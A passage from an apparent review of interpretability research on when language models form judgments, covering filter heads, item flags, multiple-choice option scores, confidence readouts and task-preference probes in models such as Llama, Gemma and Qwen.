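The heads work well for questions about meaning but barely work for questions about sound. Scores for nationality and landmarks fall in between, and they rose to 0.625 and 0.670 when the prompt opened with an instruction such as "Recall the nationality of these people". A likely reason is that the items' vectors don't always contain the relevant fact by the time the query arrives. A hint about the topic before the list therefore seems to change what the model stores at each item, before it sees the actual question.

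Causality was still 0.80 when the source lists contained no fruit, which suggests that the query carries the criterion, rather than an answer such as "Cherry" that matches "Peach" only because the two fruits resemble each other. The researchers also added the query for fruit to the query for vehicles, which in the example above gives $(1, 1)$ and matches the peach and the truck equally. On lists where only one item fitted either description, the model then chose that item 65% of the time.

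The queries do carry some information about position. When a patch failed, the model sometimes chose the item at the same list position as the source run's answer. Averaging the queries over several source prompts, each with the answer in a different position, raised the scores by 7 to 10 points. The scores in the table include this correction.

To test the keys, the researchers patched in the query for fruit as before and also swapped the keys of the target and an unrelated item, as if "Peach" and "Knife" had exchanged labels. The model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases.

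The heads are also necessary for this kind of selection. When the researchers blocked them from reading the list at the last token, accuracy on lists the model had previously got right fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they blocked the same number of random heads. Accuracy fell to 13.1% when the model had to name the first matching item, and to 9.2% for the last. But it stayed at 89.8% for counting matches and 98.6% for reporting whether the list contained a match when they blocked the heads that the same procedure had found for those tasks. The model must have some other way to apply a criterion that comes after the list in those two tasks, which the experiments did not identify.

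### Question first: marking each item

If the question comes before the list, moving the filter heads' queries from one prompt to another has almost no effect on the answer. Sharma and colleagues explain this by eager evaluation, in which the model checks each item as it reads and stores the result at that item as what they call an *is_match* flag. To answer, the model then only has to retrieve the flagged item.

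They first tried to erase the flags. For each item, they replaced its vectors at every layer with vectors for the same word in a neutral text with no question. The new vectors for "peach" still carried the word's meaning, but no longer any sign that it matched. Accuracy fell to 46.09% when the question came first but was 96.06% when it came last, so the replacement alone did little damage. The remaining 46% is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five items, which suggests that the model has a second way to find the answer.

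Next they planted a flag on the wrong item. The slides by Sharma and colleagues use the list with the peach and the truck, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model reads "Which one is the fruit?" and then the list. Left alone, it would answer "Peach".
2. In a separate run, it reads the same list after "Which one is the vehicle?" The researchers copy the vectors at the last two tokens of this prompt, where the answer is due, into the fruit run at a single layer. This can carry over the vehicle criterion, which would favour "Truck".
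3. They replace the vectors at "Monkey", at all layers, with vectors from a run that asked for an animal. In that run the monkey was the match, so its vectors should carry a flag.
4. They replace the vectors at every other item with vectors from runs in which that item was not a match. The vectors at "Watch", for example, could come from a run that asked for furniture. "Peach" loses its flag in this step.
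5. The model computes its answer. The researchers repeat the procedure, changing the layer they use in step 2.

The model should answer "Peach" or "Truck" if it compares the items with a criterion at the end, and "Monkey" if it retrieves the flagged item, even though neither the prompt nor the vectors copied in step 2 came from a request for an animal. "Monkey" ranked highest when step 2 used an early or middle layer. At a late layer, the copied vectors already contained the final decision from the vehicle run.

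With the question last, steps 3 and 4 made almost no difference. This comparison adds less than it might appear to, because the vectors at "Monkey" are the same whatever question follows the list, so the experimenters had no flag to transplant. The erasure test is the better control because its replacement vectors came from a different context.

The result with the planted flag is good evidence that the flags exist and that the model uses them. The researchers replaced whole vectors, so they did not isolate a direction that represents "match". They also did not test whether the model drops a flag when it has good reason to, such as a later note that the peach is made of wax. In terms of the three moments, the model forms these judgments after the question and before the answer.

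### Both routes at once

A model can use both strategies in the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues took the filter heads' queries from question-first prompts, put them into question-last prompts, and measured a causality of 0.398. The model had therefore encoded the criterion in those heads to some extent, even though it relied mostly on the flags.

They repeated the test on Gemma-27B and report all four combinations:

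| Queries taken from | Put into a question-last prompt | Put into a question-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question-last prompt | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question-first prompt | 0.190 | 0.055 |

In about two of every five question-first prompts (0.412), a strong query from elsewhere made Gemma choose an item that did not fit the question it had read before the list. A flag makes an item more likely to be chosen, but a competing signal can outweigh it.

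A forum post, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, uses evidence from Llama 3 models to argue that flags can't be the main mechanism, because nearly the same attention heads contribute directly to the answer in both orders. It concedes that flags could act through those same heads, which its method would not detect. For some questions, flags can't work even in principle. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't mark the first hand as the winner before reading the second.

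### An arbitrary criterion waits for the question

The list experiments are evidence against a strong version of early commitment, in which a model evaluates everything it reads in every way that might matter and only retrieves the relevant judgment when a question arrives. When the question came last, swapping in vectors from neutral text lowered accuracy by at most about four points, while blocking the heads that apply the criterion lowered it by more than 77. The model did not rely on judgments already made about a criterion it had no way to predict, which is what the training incentives would suggest.

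The model stores a good deal about each item before it reads the question. A query for fruit can find "Peach" only because the key at that word already reflects that a peach is a fruit. This information is the same whether the user wants fruit or vehicles, and it doesn't favour the peach as an answer, though someone might still call it a judgment.

Truth and sentiment are less arbitrary categories than fruit, and lazy and eager evaluation are harder to tell apart for them. Sharma and colleagues show a few short texts that mix true and false sentences, such as a description of the film *E.T.* that names Christopher Nolan as its director. Each text ends with a request to identify the false statements. The filter heads attend to the last tokens of the false sentences. The model computed the keys at those tokens before it read the request, so they may already have encoded that something was wrong.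 In that case, the lazy search would be retrieving a judgment the model had made eagerly. But these are hand-picked examples without an intervention, and the model could instead have worked out which sentences were false while processing the request, before the filter heads pointed to them.

### Objects in boxes

A list of items doesn't change as the model reads, but many texts describe things that do. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses short texts that place objects in seven boxes, then add, remove or move some of them. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Nothing before that sentence shows which box it will be about, though the model could keep a running record of all seven.

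The main results come from CodeLlama-13B, which Meta trained on code as well as text. At the final "the", linear probes predicted whether a given object was in the requested box with nearly 0.9 accuracy, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Probes for which of the seven boxes held each object stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. These probes did no better on the vector at the full stop before the final sentence. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers a box's contents once the text names the box, which is another case of lazy evaluation.

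Removals are an exception. When the model reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it marks the removal in its vectors before it is asked about any box. Probes could read this mark at both "jar" and the box number, and more accurately at the box number. Erasing the mark at "jar" in the early layers brought the jar back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number had no effect on whether the model listed the jar. The model was using a record that the jar had been removed, without using the record of which box it had left.

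This predicts a particular mistake. Suppose the hat is in Box 3 and the text includes an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0, which should have no effect. The hat should still be in Box 3, but CodeLlama left it out in 84% of such cases and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the mark in these failures restored the hat in 66% of cases for CodeLlama and 59% for Llama.

In another test, the text describes removing an object and then putting it into a different box. CodeLlama still omitted the object 62% of the time, although the later sentence gave it a clear reason to drop the earlier mark. Erasing the mark fixed only 24% of those failures, so the way the model combines the two instructions probably causes much of the problem. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this mistake.

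The mark is a clear example of something the model computes before the question and uses afterwards. It is more like a record than a judgment, and unlike a preference for fruit, it is relevant to almost anything the text could say next about the object.

### Letters: what a word carries and what a question adds

A question can also bring out a property that the model already stores with a word. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated what is stored with the word from what the question brings out, using 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They compared a sentence with no question, 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.', with the prompt 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. They trained linear probes to predict the last letter from the vectors at the word and at the end of the prompt, and tested the probes on unseen words.

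A word's length and the set of letters it contains are enough to predict its last letter about 55% of the time. The researchers therefore report how far each probe exceeds the best prediction from such clues. These are the averages over the 16 models, without any worked examples in the prompt:

| Where the probe reads | Last letter | Word length |
|---|---|---|
| At the word, no question | +0.314 | +0.003 |
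| End of the prompt, no question | +0.115 | +0.029 |
| End of the prompt, with the question | +0.356 | +0.193 |

The model represents a word's last letter at the word itself, before any question about it. About 70% of that information is already in the token's initial vector, before the first layer. It is part of the model's stored knowledge of the word rather than a result of evaluating the text. By contrast, the probes found almost no information about word length at the word beyond what the simple clues predict, so the model seems to work out the length when the question requires it.

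The question contributes more in larger models, and this increase occurs only in the later layers. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the probe did worse at the end of the question (+0.257) than at the word itself in the neutral sentence (+0.307). In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it did better at the end of the question (+0.434 against +0.344). For the last letter, about 70% of the question's effect depended on asking for that letter specifically. A different question about the word's spelling or length contributed only 8%.

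Acharya and colleagues also tested whether putting a question before the word changes what the model stores at the word, as the flags would lead one to expect. At first it seemed to, because the last letter was easier to read at the word in all 16 models when the question came first, by 0.062 on average. But the prompts also began differently, so the researchers ran a follow-up with criteria they had fixed in advance. It compared 'The last letter of the word "cat" is' with 'In the word "cat", the last letter is', which puts the word before the question.

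The question-first version was ahead by only 0.021, and in only 11 of the 16 models, one fewer than the criteria required. Changing the opening from "The word" to "In the word", which adds no question, moved the result by 0.041. The researchers therefore report no measurable effect of the question beyond that of different wording, but the experiment does not rule one out. For word length, which was not one of the main tests, the question-first version was ahead in all 16 models, by 0.089, while the change of opening moved the result by 0.063.

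This null result is compatible with the flags in Llama-70B. The probes tested for the identity of a letter, whereas a flag records whether an item fits a request, and a prompt with a single word gives the model nothing to choose between. The letter study also used smaller models and did not intervene on their vectors, so it doesn't show whether the models use any of the information the probes found.

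### Tasks that take shape just before the answer

Besides evaluating items, the model has to represent its task, and that representation changes over the course of a prompt. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied this in Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights. Their prompts taught a task through examples, such as pairing words with their opposites ("true" with "false"), and then gave a new word. Each word followed the label "Q:" and each answer followed "A:".

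The researchers copied the vector at the colon just before the answer, from one middle layer, into the same place in a prompt that contained a new word but no examples. The model could often give the opposite of the new word, as if it had seen the examples. The vector therefore holds the task in a form that works in another prompt, and the researchers call this a *transferrable* representation.

Next they took vectors from the other tokens that every example shared: the "Q", the colon after it, the "A" and the line break. Moving these vectors to the matching tokens of the new prompt restored almost no accuracy on most tasks. But a linear decoder could use the vector from any one of these tokens to identify, almost perfectly, which of 14 tasks the model was doing. The decoder may have partly relied on the tasks' different vocabularies, although it remained accurate on a subset of tasks that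 shared the same words. Information about the task is therefore present through most of the prompt, but the form that transfers to a new prompt appears mainly where the model has to answer. Sharma and colleagues also found the criterion there, in the filter heads' queries.

The separation isn't complete. Vectors from the colon after "Q" partly restored the task when the researchers moved them to the colon before the answer. Two tasks that involved counting transferred poorly from any single token. Even after 32 examples, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples produced. When a prompt called for a different task on each of several words, the vector at the colon mostly represented only the first task. Representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers.

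These prompts don't test judgments formed before the question, because the examples reveal the task before the model reads the new word. They do raise a puzzle about the flags, since a model that marks the peach as it reads the list needs the criterion at "Peach", well before the answer is due. Li and colleagues tested labels, punctuation and line breaks, not the words that the task applies to, and they moved one vector at one layer at a time. A model could fetch the criterion by attention at each item, or spread it over several tokens, and use it to mark items without forming a vector that transfers to another prompt.

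## Multiple choice: scoring each option before choosing the letter

Multiple-choice experiments test whether the model decides before it has to answer, as the marks on list items in question-first prompts suggest it might. They can't show whether it forms a judgment before seeing the question, because the question usually comes first in the prompt.

The format also requires the model to do two things. Asked for the colour of corn, it has to pick "yellow" from the options and then find the matching letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) call the second step *symbol binding* in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. They patched the vector at the last token of the prompt and found that a few middle layers, mainly through attention, determined which letter the model gave. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, the key layer was 24, and later layers mostly made the chosen letter more probable. When the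 labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo sometimes favoured the usual letters A to D until the last few layers.

Also in 2024, *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues) studied attention heads that select an option and copy it, because a model may encode the right answer and still fail to give its letter. But an experiment that intervenes only at the last token can miss a decision the model made earlier in the prompt.

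### A score at the end of each option

Wong and colleagues therefore looked at earlier tokens in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used two sets of questions with four lettered options each. The first has 100 questions of the form "This object is white. What color is this object?" These questions say "this object" instead of a name such as "banana" so that the model can't answer from memory. The second has 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. Every prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the natural next token is a letter.

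The researchers trained a linear probe on the vector at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was the winner. They used 90% of ARC-Easy for training and kept all the options of a question together in either the training or the test set. Besides AUROC, they measured how often the winning option had the highest of the four scores. If the scores at the four line breaks are 0.30, 0.72, 0.15 and 0.20, the probe's prediction is B. Both measures were low in the early layers, rose through the middle of the network and stayed high to the end.

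The same probe, without retraining, then scored a perfect 1.0 on both measures for the colour questions, from layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen, so it had clearly learned something that isn't specific to school science. But a probe could pass the colour test by detecting which option appears in the question, since only the right colour does. Wong and colleagues trained on ARC-Easy to avoid this shortcut, yet the right answer to a science question may also be more closely related to the question's words than the wrong ones are. A test set in which the wrong options repeat words from the question would be more convincing.

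Models can also sometimes identify the right option without seeing the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that four models, shown only the options from three datasets, beat a simple majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 percentage points. The probe may therefore be partly detecting that an option looks like a right answer, whatever the question. Pairing the same options with different questions would show how much this contributes to the probe's results.

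The labels are also ambiguous, because Wong and colleagues describe the winner as the correct option in some places and as the option the model selects in others. These are the same whenever the model is right, so the results don't show which one the probe identifies when the model makes a mistake.

### Relabelling the options

A model could score each option without having chosen one, so the researchers trained a second probe to predict, from a single vector, which of the four options would win. They applied it at the line breaks after the last option and at each token of "Answer: (". The winner became readable in the middle layers at the line breaks, but at the answer tokens it stayed hard to read until the late layers, where the probe's accuracy rose sharply.

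In an ordinary prompt, the third option is always C, so a probe that names "C" might be reading either a place in the list or a letter. To find out which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and left the texts in place. Suppose the question is which gas plants take in from the air:

| Place in list | Ordinary prompt | Relabelled prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A) oxygen | (B) oxygen |
| 2 | (B) helium | (D) helium |
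| 3 | (C) carbon dioxide | (A) carbon dioxide |
| 4 | (D) neon | (C) neon |

The right answer to the relabelled prompt is A, but it is still third in the list. The researchers train the probe only on ordinary prompts. If the vector represents the winning option's position, the probe will still output "C", the label it learned for third place. If the vector represents the letter the model will give, the probe will output "A". The researchers score the same outputs against both the position and the new letter.

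Right after the last option, the probe did well in the middle layers when Wong and colleagues scored it by the winning option's place, but its accuracy collapsed in every layer when they scored it by letter. Near the answer, accuracy by letter rose almost to its maximum in the late layers, while accuracy by place collapsed. The model thus represents which option wins before it represents which letter to give. Wong and colleagues call this a two-stage mechanism, in which the model selects a winner and later binds it to a letter.

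The late signal for the letter may reflect only the word the model is about to write, which is the problem Han and colleagues identified. The early signal is more interesting because it appears at the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer", and follows the option when its letter changes.

### The winner signal does not control the answer

To test whether the model uses that early signal, the researchers patched in only the part of a clean run's vectors that the four-way probe reads. The patch had a negligible effect on the answer after the last option, where the winner's place was easy to read, and at the word "Answer". The effect grew at the colon and jumped at the opening bracket, where it exceeded 1, meaning that the clean answer's logit ended up higher than in the clean run.

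The scores at the individual options behaved differently. Take a white object and the options "(A) white" and "(B) grey", so that the answer is A. In a second prompt, the texts change places, giving "(A) grey" and "(B) white", and the answer is B. The researchers moved the per-option probe's readings from the clean prompt to the second prompt in two ways. Matching by letter puts the high score from "(A) white" on "(A) grey" and the low score on "(B) white". Matching by text puts the high score on "white", which has a high score already. They also ran a version in which the letters change places and the texts stay where they are. These are the shares of the difference in logits that each transfer restored:

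| Model and change in the second prompt | Scores matched by letter | Scores matched by text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters swapped | 0.870 | −0.01 |
| Llama, texts swapped | 0.747 | −0.281 |
| Qwen, letters swapped | 0.450 | 0.047 |
| Qwen, texts swapped | 0.380 | −0.003 |

Wong and colleagues infer that the score is tied to the letter, but a simpler reading also fits the numbers. Matching by letter marks a wrong option as right, and the answer moves to that option. Matching by text mostly rewrites scores that were already in place, so it should change the answer little. On this reading, the experiment shows that the model uses a score stored at each option, and that changing this one score can have a large effect on the answer.

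Patches that replaced the whole vector at the line breaks, instead of the score alone, suggest that the option's letter is stored there too. When vectors were matched by text, the vector for "white" carried its old letter, and the patch restored between 0.70 and 1.02 of the difference. The model could answer by finding the option with the best score and copying the letter stored with it. It would not need a separate summary of the winner after the last option, which may be why patching that summary had so little effect. That patch also left the scores at the earlier options unchanged, so the model could have worked out the winner again at later tokens.

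The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that models "commit to a winning option before they are prompted to respond". The results section acknowledges that the signals after the last option don't by themselves determine the answer, and the abstract uses the weaker word "select". If a judgment has to shape the output to count as a commitment, the evidence supports commitment for the per-option scores but not for the winner signal after the last option. The experiments also don't show that either kind of signal resists change, because the researchers didn't give the model a reason to revise its judgment, such as a correction after the options.

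### How other models use the score

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) had already found the same arrangement in a larger commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model when the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. They split its vectors into component features and found some that mark a correct answer at the tokens of "1945". The attention heads that fetch the answer attend to these features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers suppressed the features at 1945 and added them at a wrong date, the model chose a different option.

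Kamath and colleagues also examined how Claude judges correctness in yes-or-no questions, such as whether a banana is yellow. Some heads respond when the object and the colour fit together, and others when they clash. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "yes" to "no". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question. The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23 without computing the sum first. A model may therefore be able to score an option without first producing its own answer. However, these are case studies of a few prompts, and the researchers could not fully trace how the "correct answer" features arise in the question about the war.

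A high score doesn't have to mean that the model has the facts right. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, gave four families of models factual questions with four options, some with a passage before the options that argued for a wrong one. They selected questions that the models answered correctly without the passage and incorrectly with it. In Llama-3, most of the effect went through one attention head in layer 17, which copies whichever option it attends to. How strongly it attends to token $j$ is approximately

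$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q \cdot r_T)\; c\; (u_k \cdot r_j)$$

where $r_T$ is the vector at the end of the prompt, $r_j$ is the vector at the option's token, $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed directions and $c$ is a positive constant. The first two factors are the same for every option, so the ranking depends on a single number stored at each option, $u_k \cdot r_j$.

Suppose the shared factors multiply to 2 and the four options have readings of 0.5, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.1. After the softmax, and ignoring all other tokens, the second option gets about 79% of the attention. If a persuasive passage raises the fourth option's reading to 2.0, that option gets about 69% and the second drops to 25%, so the head now copies the fourth even though the facts about the second haven't changed.

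In the real model, restoring only this head's attention pattern from the run without the passage raised the probability of the right option by an average of 42 percentage points. Restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47. Adding the direction to the head's key at the end of any option made the models choose that option more often. Earlier heads, which attend to keywords in the persuasive passage, alter the score while the model processes the options. The score is therefore better described as a measure of how eligible an option is, given everything the model has read, than as a record of what is true. The models keep some information that separates the right option from the one the passage promotes. A small trained correction to the heads' keys used this information to raise accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points, while preserving over 95% of the answers to questions without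 a persuasive passage.

Smaller edits often achieve much less. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for component features that predict mistakes in two small Gemma 3 models across eight datasets. Such features could distinguish wrong answers from right ones at the last token of the prompt, with an average AUROC of 0.715. The researchers filtered out features that depended heavily on the letters, format or order of the options, then edited the rest one at a time. Editing these features in the question or the options corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen features.

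The edits to the options changed all of them together, which would leave their ranking much the same if the feature scores each option, so this result need not contradict the large effects in Llama and Qwen. Edits to only the correct option or the strongest wrong one are a fairer comparison. Of 14,595 such edits, 6 corrected a wrong answer and 14 made a correct one wrong. Single features therefore rarely control the choice in these models, although a probe's direction can combine many features and have a larger effect.

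### Options whose correctness depends on later text

The forum post that disputes item flags was aimed at this kind of score. Its theoretical argument, that an option's correctness can depend on what comes after it, applies beyond rock-paper-scissors. A prompt may also add an important detail after the options, or put the question last. The model can't go back to correct the score when it reaches that later text. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which the model can't use a passage when processing options that come before it.

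This rules out a fixed score at each option as the whole mechanism, but the two-stage account also allows the model to compare options, since it has read all of them by the line break after the last one. There are also signs that the model keeps a running tally. When Wong and colleagues plotted the vectors at the option letters, those at C formed separate groups depending on whether B was correct.

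*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) provides further evidence that models relate the options to one another. In 14 models, the vectors at different options became more clearly related in the late layers, after a stage in which the whole prompt's vectors varied along only a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, this compression was strongest about 11% of the way through the network, while a readout of the right answer was most accurate at about 74%. Eliasof also replaced the vectors at one option with those of a different text of the same length. In two models, the new text became the top choice in only about one case in ten, but this still shows that the later layers were using what the model had stored at the option.

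The empirical part of the objection compares the attention heads a model uses when the question comes first with those it uses when the question comes last. The post's author took three pairings of a Llama 3 model with a type of question, each with at least 90% accuracy in both orders, and listed the heads that supplied 80% of the direct contribution to the right letter. The top heads were the same, and ranked in the same order, whether the question came first or last. The author infers that the model mainly relies on something other than a correctness score in both cases.

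That inference is too strong. A head's direct contribution is what it adds directly to the final prediction, so the method finds the heads that write the letter. The two-stage account predicts that these heads will be the same in both orders, because the model has to output a letter either way. They could attend to an option because of a stored score when the question comes first, and because of a search like that of the filter heads when it comes last.

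Choosing only cases with high accuracy in both orders also favours questions that the model can answer without scoring the options during reading. The accuracy figures used to choose those cases suggest that such scoring normally helps. On ARC-Easy, moving the question to the end lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 91.8% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, from 98.0% to 85.6% for its base version, and from 91.6% to 55.2% for the 8-billion-parameter base model. However, models may also be less used to prompts with the question last, which could explain the drop.

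The objection therefore defeats its target, the claim that a correctness score explains all multiple-choice answering, but it doesn't undermine the intervention results. Relative questions would be a better test of the two-stage account. If that account is right, a probe at the first hand in rock-paper-scissors should do no better than guessing, and a probe after the second hand should identify the winner. The colour and science questions can't settle this, because most of them have an option that is right whatever the others are.

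## Evaluations formed when no question has been asked

To show what a model evaluates without being asked, an experiment must first give it something to read, such as an answer, a task or a user's message, and ask for an evaluation only afterwards or not at all. Several experiments from 2026 follow this order and provide the most direct evidence about judgments formed before the question.

Some of these prompts contain a question but don't ask whether the answer is correct. For example, a prompt might contain "What is the capital of Australia?" followed by "Sydney", without asking whether "Sydney" is right. Whether a judgment of correctness counts as early depends on this second question.

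### Whether an answer is right

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, had models answer questions on mathematics, science, trivia and a range of exam subjects. They then gave each model a new prompt containing the question, its own answer and the request "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." The request comes after the answer, so the causal mask prevents the vectors at the answer from depending on it.

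At three points in the prompt, the researchers averaged the final-layer vectors for right answers and subtracted the average for wrong ones. The difference is a direction $w$, and they scored each new vector $r$ as $w \cdot r$. This method is cruder than a trained probe, but it generalized better when the instructions changed.

| Where the readout was fitted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token of the answer, before the request | 0.741 |
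| After the request | 0.812 |
| Just before the verdict | 0.818 |

The figures are averages over 14 pairings of a model with a question set, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In all 14 pairings, the readout did better just before the verdict than at the answer. Still, about three quarters of its final advantage over guessing was already present before the request.

The request seems to change the form of the judgment as well as its strength. When the researchers applied the direction fitted at the answer after the request, it scored only 0.703, compared with 0.812 for a direction fitted after the request.

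The 0.741 should be interpreted with some caution. The labels come from an answer key, so the readout measures information about whether the answer is right, which may differ from the model's own judgment. Models also get hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, so part of the score could come from detecting difficulty. In a separate test, the researchers removed that cue by using ready-made answers from two of the datasets, half of them right and half wrong. The readout scored between 0.85 and 0.89, but it was taken just before the verdict, so this result doesn't show how much difficulty contributes to the 0.741.

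Steering along the readout direction changed the models' verdicts. Adding the direction at three quarters of the model's depth raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" by 2.39 per standard deviation, while random directions had almost no effect. As the dose went from −1 to +1, the share of answers that the models called correct rose by 9.3 percentage points. However, the researchers had fitted this direction to activations after the request, so the experiment doesn't show that the models use the signal that can be decoded at the answer itself.

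The "label-free" part of the method solves a different problem. When the request becomes "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", a readout fitted under the original wording falls from 0.815 to 0.650, because the final-layer vector also reflects how the model has to express its judgment. To separate the two, the researchers compare vectors for the same input under different instructions, such as replying with "Yes" or "No" and replying with "A" or "B". The input is the same in each pair, so a difference that recurs across many pairs probably comes from the instruction. The recurring directions form the columns of a matrix $E$, and the researchers remove them from the readout:

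$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^{\top})\,w$$

If $E$ contained only the direction $(0, 1, 0)$ and $w$ were $(0.8, -0.6, 0.4)$, the result would be $(0.8, 0, 0.4)$. In the real models, $E$ typically has eight directions. Finding these directions doesn't require an answer key, although fitting $w$ does.

The corrected readout scores 0.802 on the negated request. The researchers also fitted a version to the models' own "Yes" and "No" replies and examined cases where a model contradicted itself when the question was negated. In those cases, the corrected version still predicted the original reply from the negated prompt's vectors, with an AUROC of 0.953. The judgment was more stable than the reply, which resembles the multiple-choice experiments, where models select an option before they attach a letter to it. All of this happens after the request, so it is evidence about how models express a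 judgment, not about when they form it.

### How confident the model is

The evidence on confidence goes further, because it includes interventions at a token that comes before the request. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma 3 27B as it rates its confidence in its own answers to trivia questions. The prompt contains a question, Gemma's answer, a line break and then the request for a rating. The prompt ends with a colon, and Gemma then gives a rating in words, such as "Almost certain", without writing out any reasoning.

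Gemma could compute its confidence at the final colon, after the request for a rating. Or it could evaluate the answer at the line break, store the result there and retrieve it at the colon. The researchers chose the line break over the last word of the answer because changing that word's vector might affect the rating by changing the answer's content. The 0.741 readout of correctness has this ambiguity.

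They first tried steering with the difference between vectors from high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, which is consistent with a signal that forms at the line break and reaches the colon later. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break, the token just before the answer, or the answer's first token.

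Next they damaged the answer by replacing the input vectors of its tokens with averages from other trials, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. With the answer still damaged, they restored the original vector at the line break, at one layer. This brought back part of the original confidence and worked best at layer 25. Restoring the token after the line break had no effect. In a converse test, they left the answer intact and replaced the line break's vector with an average one, which partly disrupted the rating.

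The line break might still hold only a copy of the answer, not an evaluation of it. To test this, the researchers moved its vector between trials. When the line break after a high-confidence answer received the vector from a low-confidence one, Gemma's stated confidence dropped, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with the same level of confidence, so they weren't just damage from inserting a foreign vector.

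Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how information from the answer reaches the colon. The line break collects this information, and the colon then gets it from the line break, directly or through the tokens in between. The colon doesn't compute the rating from scratch by attending to the question and answer.

The stored quantity seems to be an evaluation of the answer, not just the probability that Gemma gave to the answer's tokens as it wrote them. The stored vectors explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that those probabilities did not. Steering at the token that produces the first word of the answer also had no effect, although a quantity left over from writing would be expected to begin there.

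This is the clearest case so far of a judgment that a model forms before the request and uses afterwards. The researchers found similar evidence in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small 24B, a reasoning model. The effects at the line break are only partial, though, and Kumaran and colleagues accept that other mechanisms may contribute to the rating. None of these interventions tests whether the stored confidence resists change. A request for a confidence rating is also easy to anticipate, because a model that has just given an answer may need an estimate of its reliability for many purposes, such as deciding whether to add a caveat.

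### Which tasks a model prefers

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for an evaluation of the user's request itself. They showed Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B two tasks at a time and had each model choose which one to carry out. From many choices, they calculated a utility for each task, which is high if the model usually chose that task. The 6,000 tasks came from chat logs, collections of instructions, mathematics problems and sets of harmful or difficult requests.

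The probe never saw these choices being made. In separate runs, each model read a single task and nothing else, and the researchers saved the vector $x$ at the marker that ends the user's message. They then fitted

$$\hat\mu = w \cdot x + b$$

to predict the task's utility $\mu$. They call $w$ the *preference vector*. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual utility was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. It was still 0.834 and 0.872 when the new tasks belonged to a topic that the probe had not seen in training.

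At the point where the probe reads, the prompt has not yet mentioned a second task, a choice or a preference, so nobody has asked the model for an evaluation. A representation of how acceptable the task is is still useful to the model, because it is about to respond and may have to decide whether to help or refuse.

To test causation, the researchers returned to prompts with two tasks, using 150 pairs in both orders. At layer 23 of Gemma, they added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. With a dose of 6% of the vectors' average length, Gemma's chance of choosing the favoured task was about 0.99. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 0.01, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose which range of doses to report after seeing the results, but the effect is too large for that to matter much.

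Steering one task alone had a weaker effect. When both tasks were benign, steering one down made Gemma choose the other every time, but steering one up made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it, perhaps because Gemma already rated most benign tasks highly. Steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32, a mismatch like those in the multiple-choice experiments.

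These prompts set up an explicit choice, unlike the ones used to train the probe. The steering therefore shows that the direction controls choices, but not that the model forms an evaluation when no choice has been mentioned and uses it in a later decision. A more direct test would present the tasks first, ask for the choice afterwards, and change only the vectors at the tasks.

### Emotion vectors and the order of the question

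An experiment at Anthropic also compares a model's preferences with what it represents as it reads, but in this experiment the question comes first. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's vectors over the stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave them an *emotion vector* for each emotion, such as "blissful" or "hostile". The vector represents the concept of the emotion, and the researchers stress that it doesn't imply the model feels anything.

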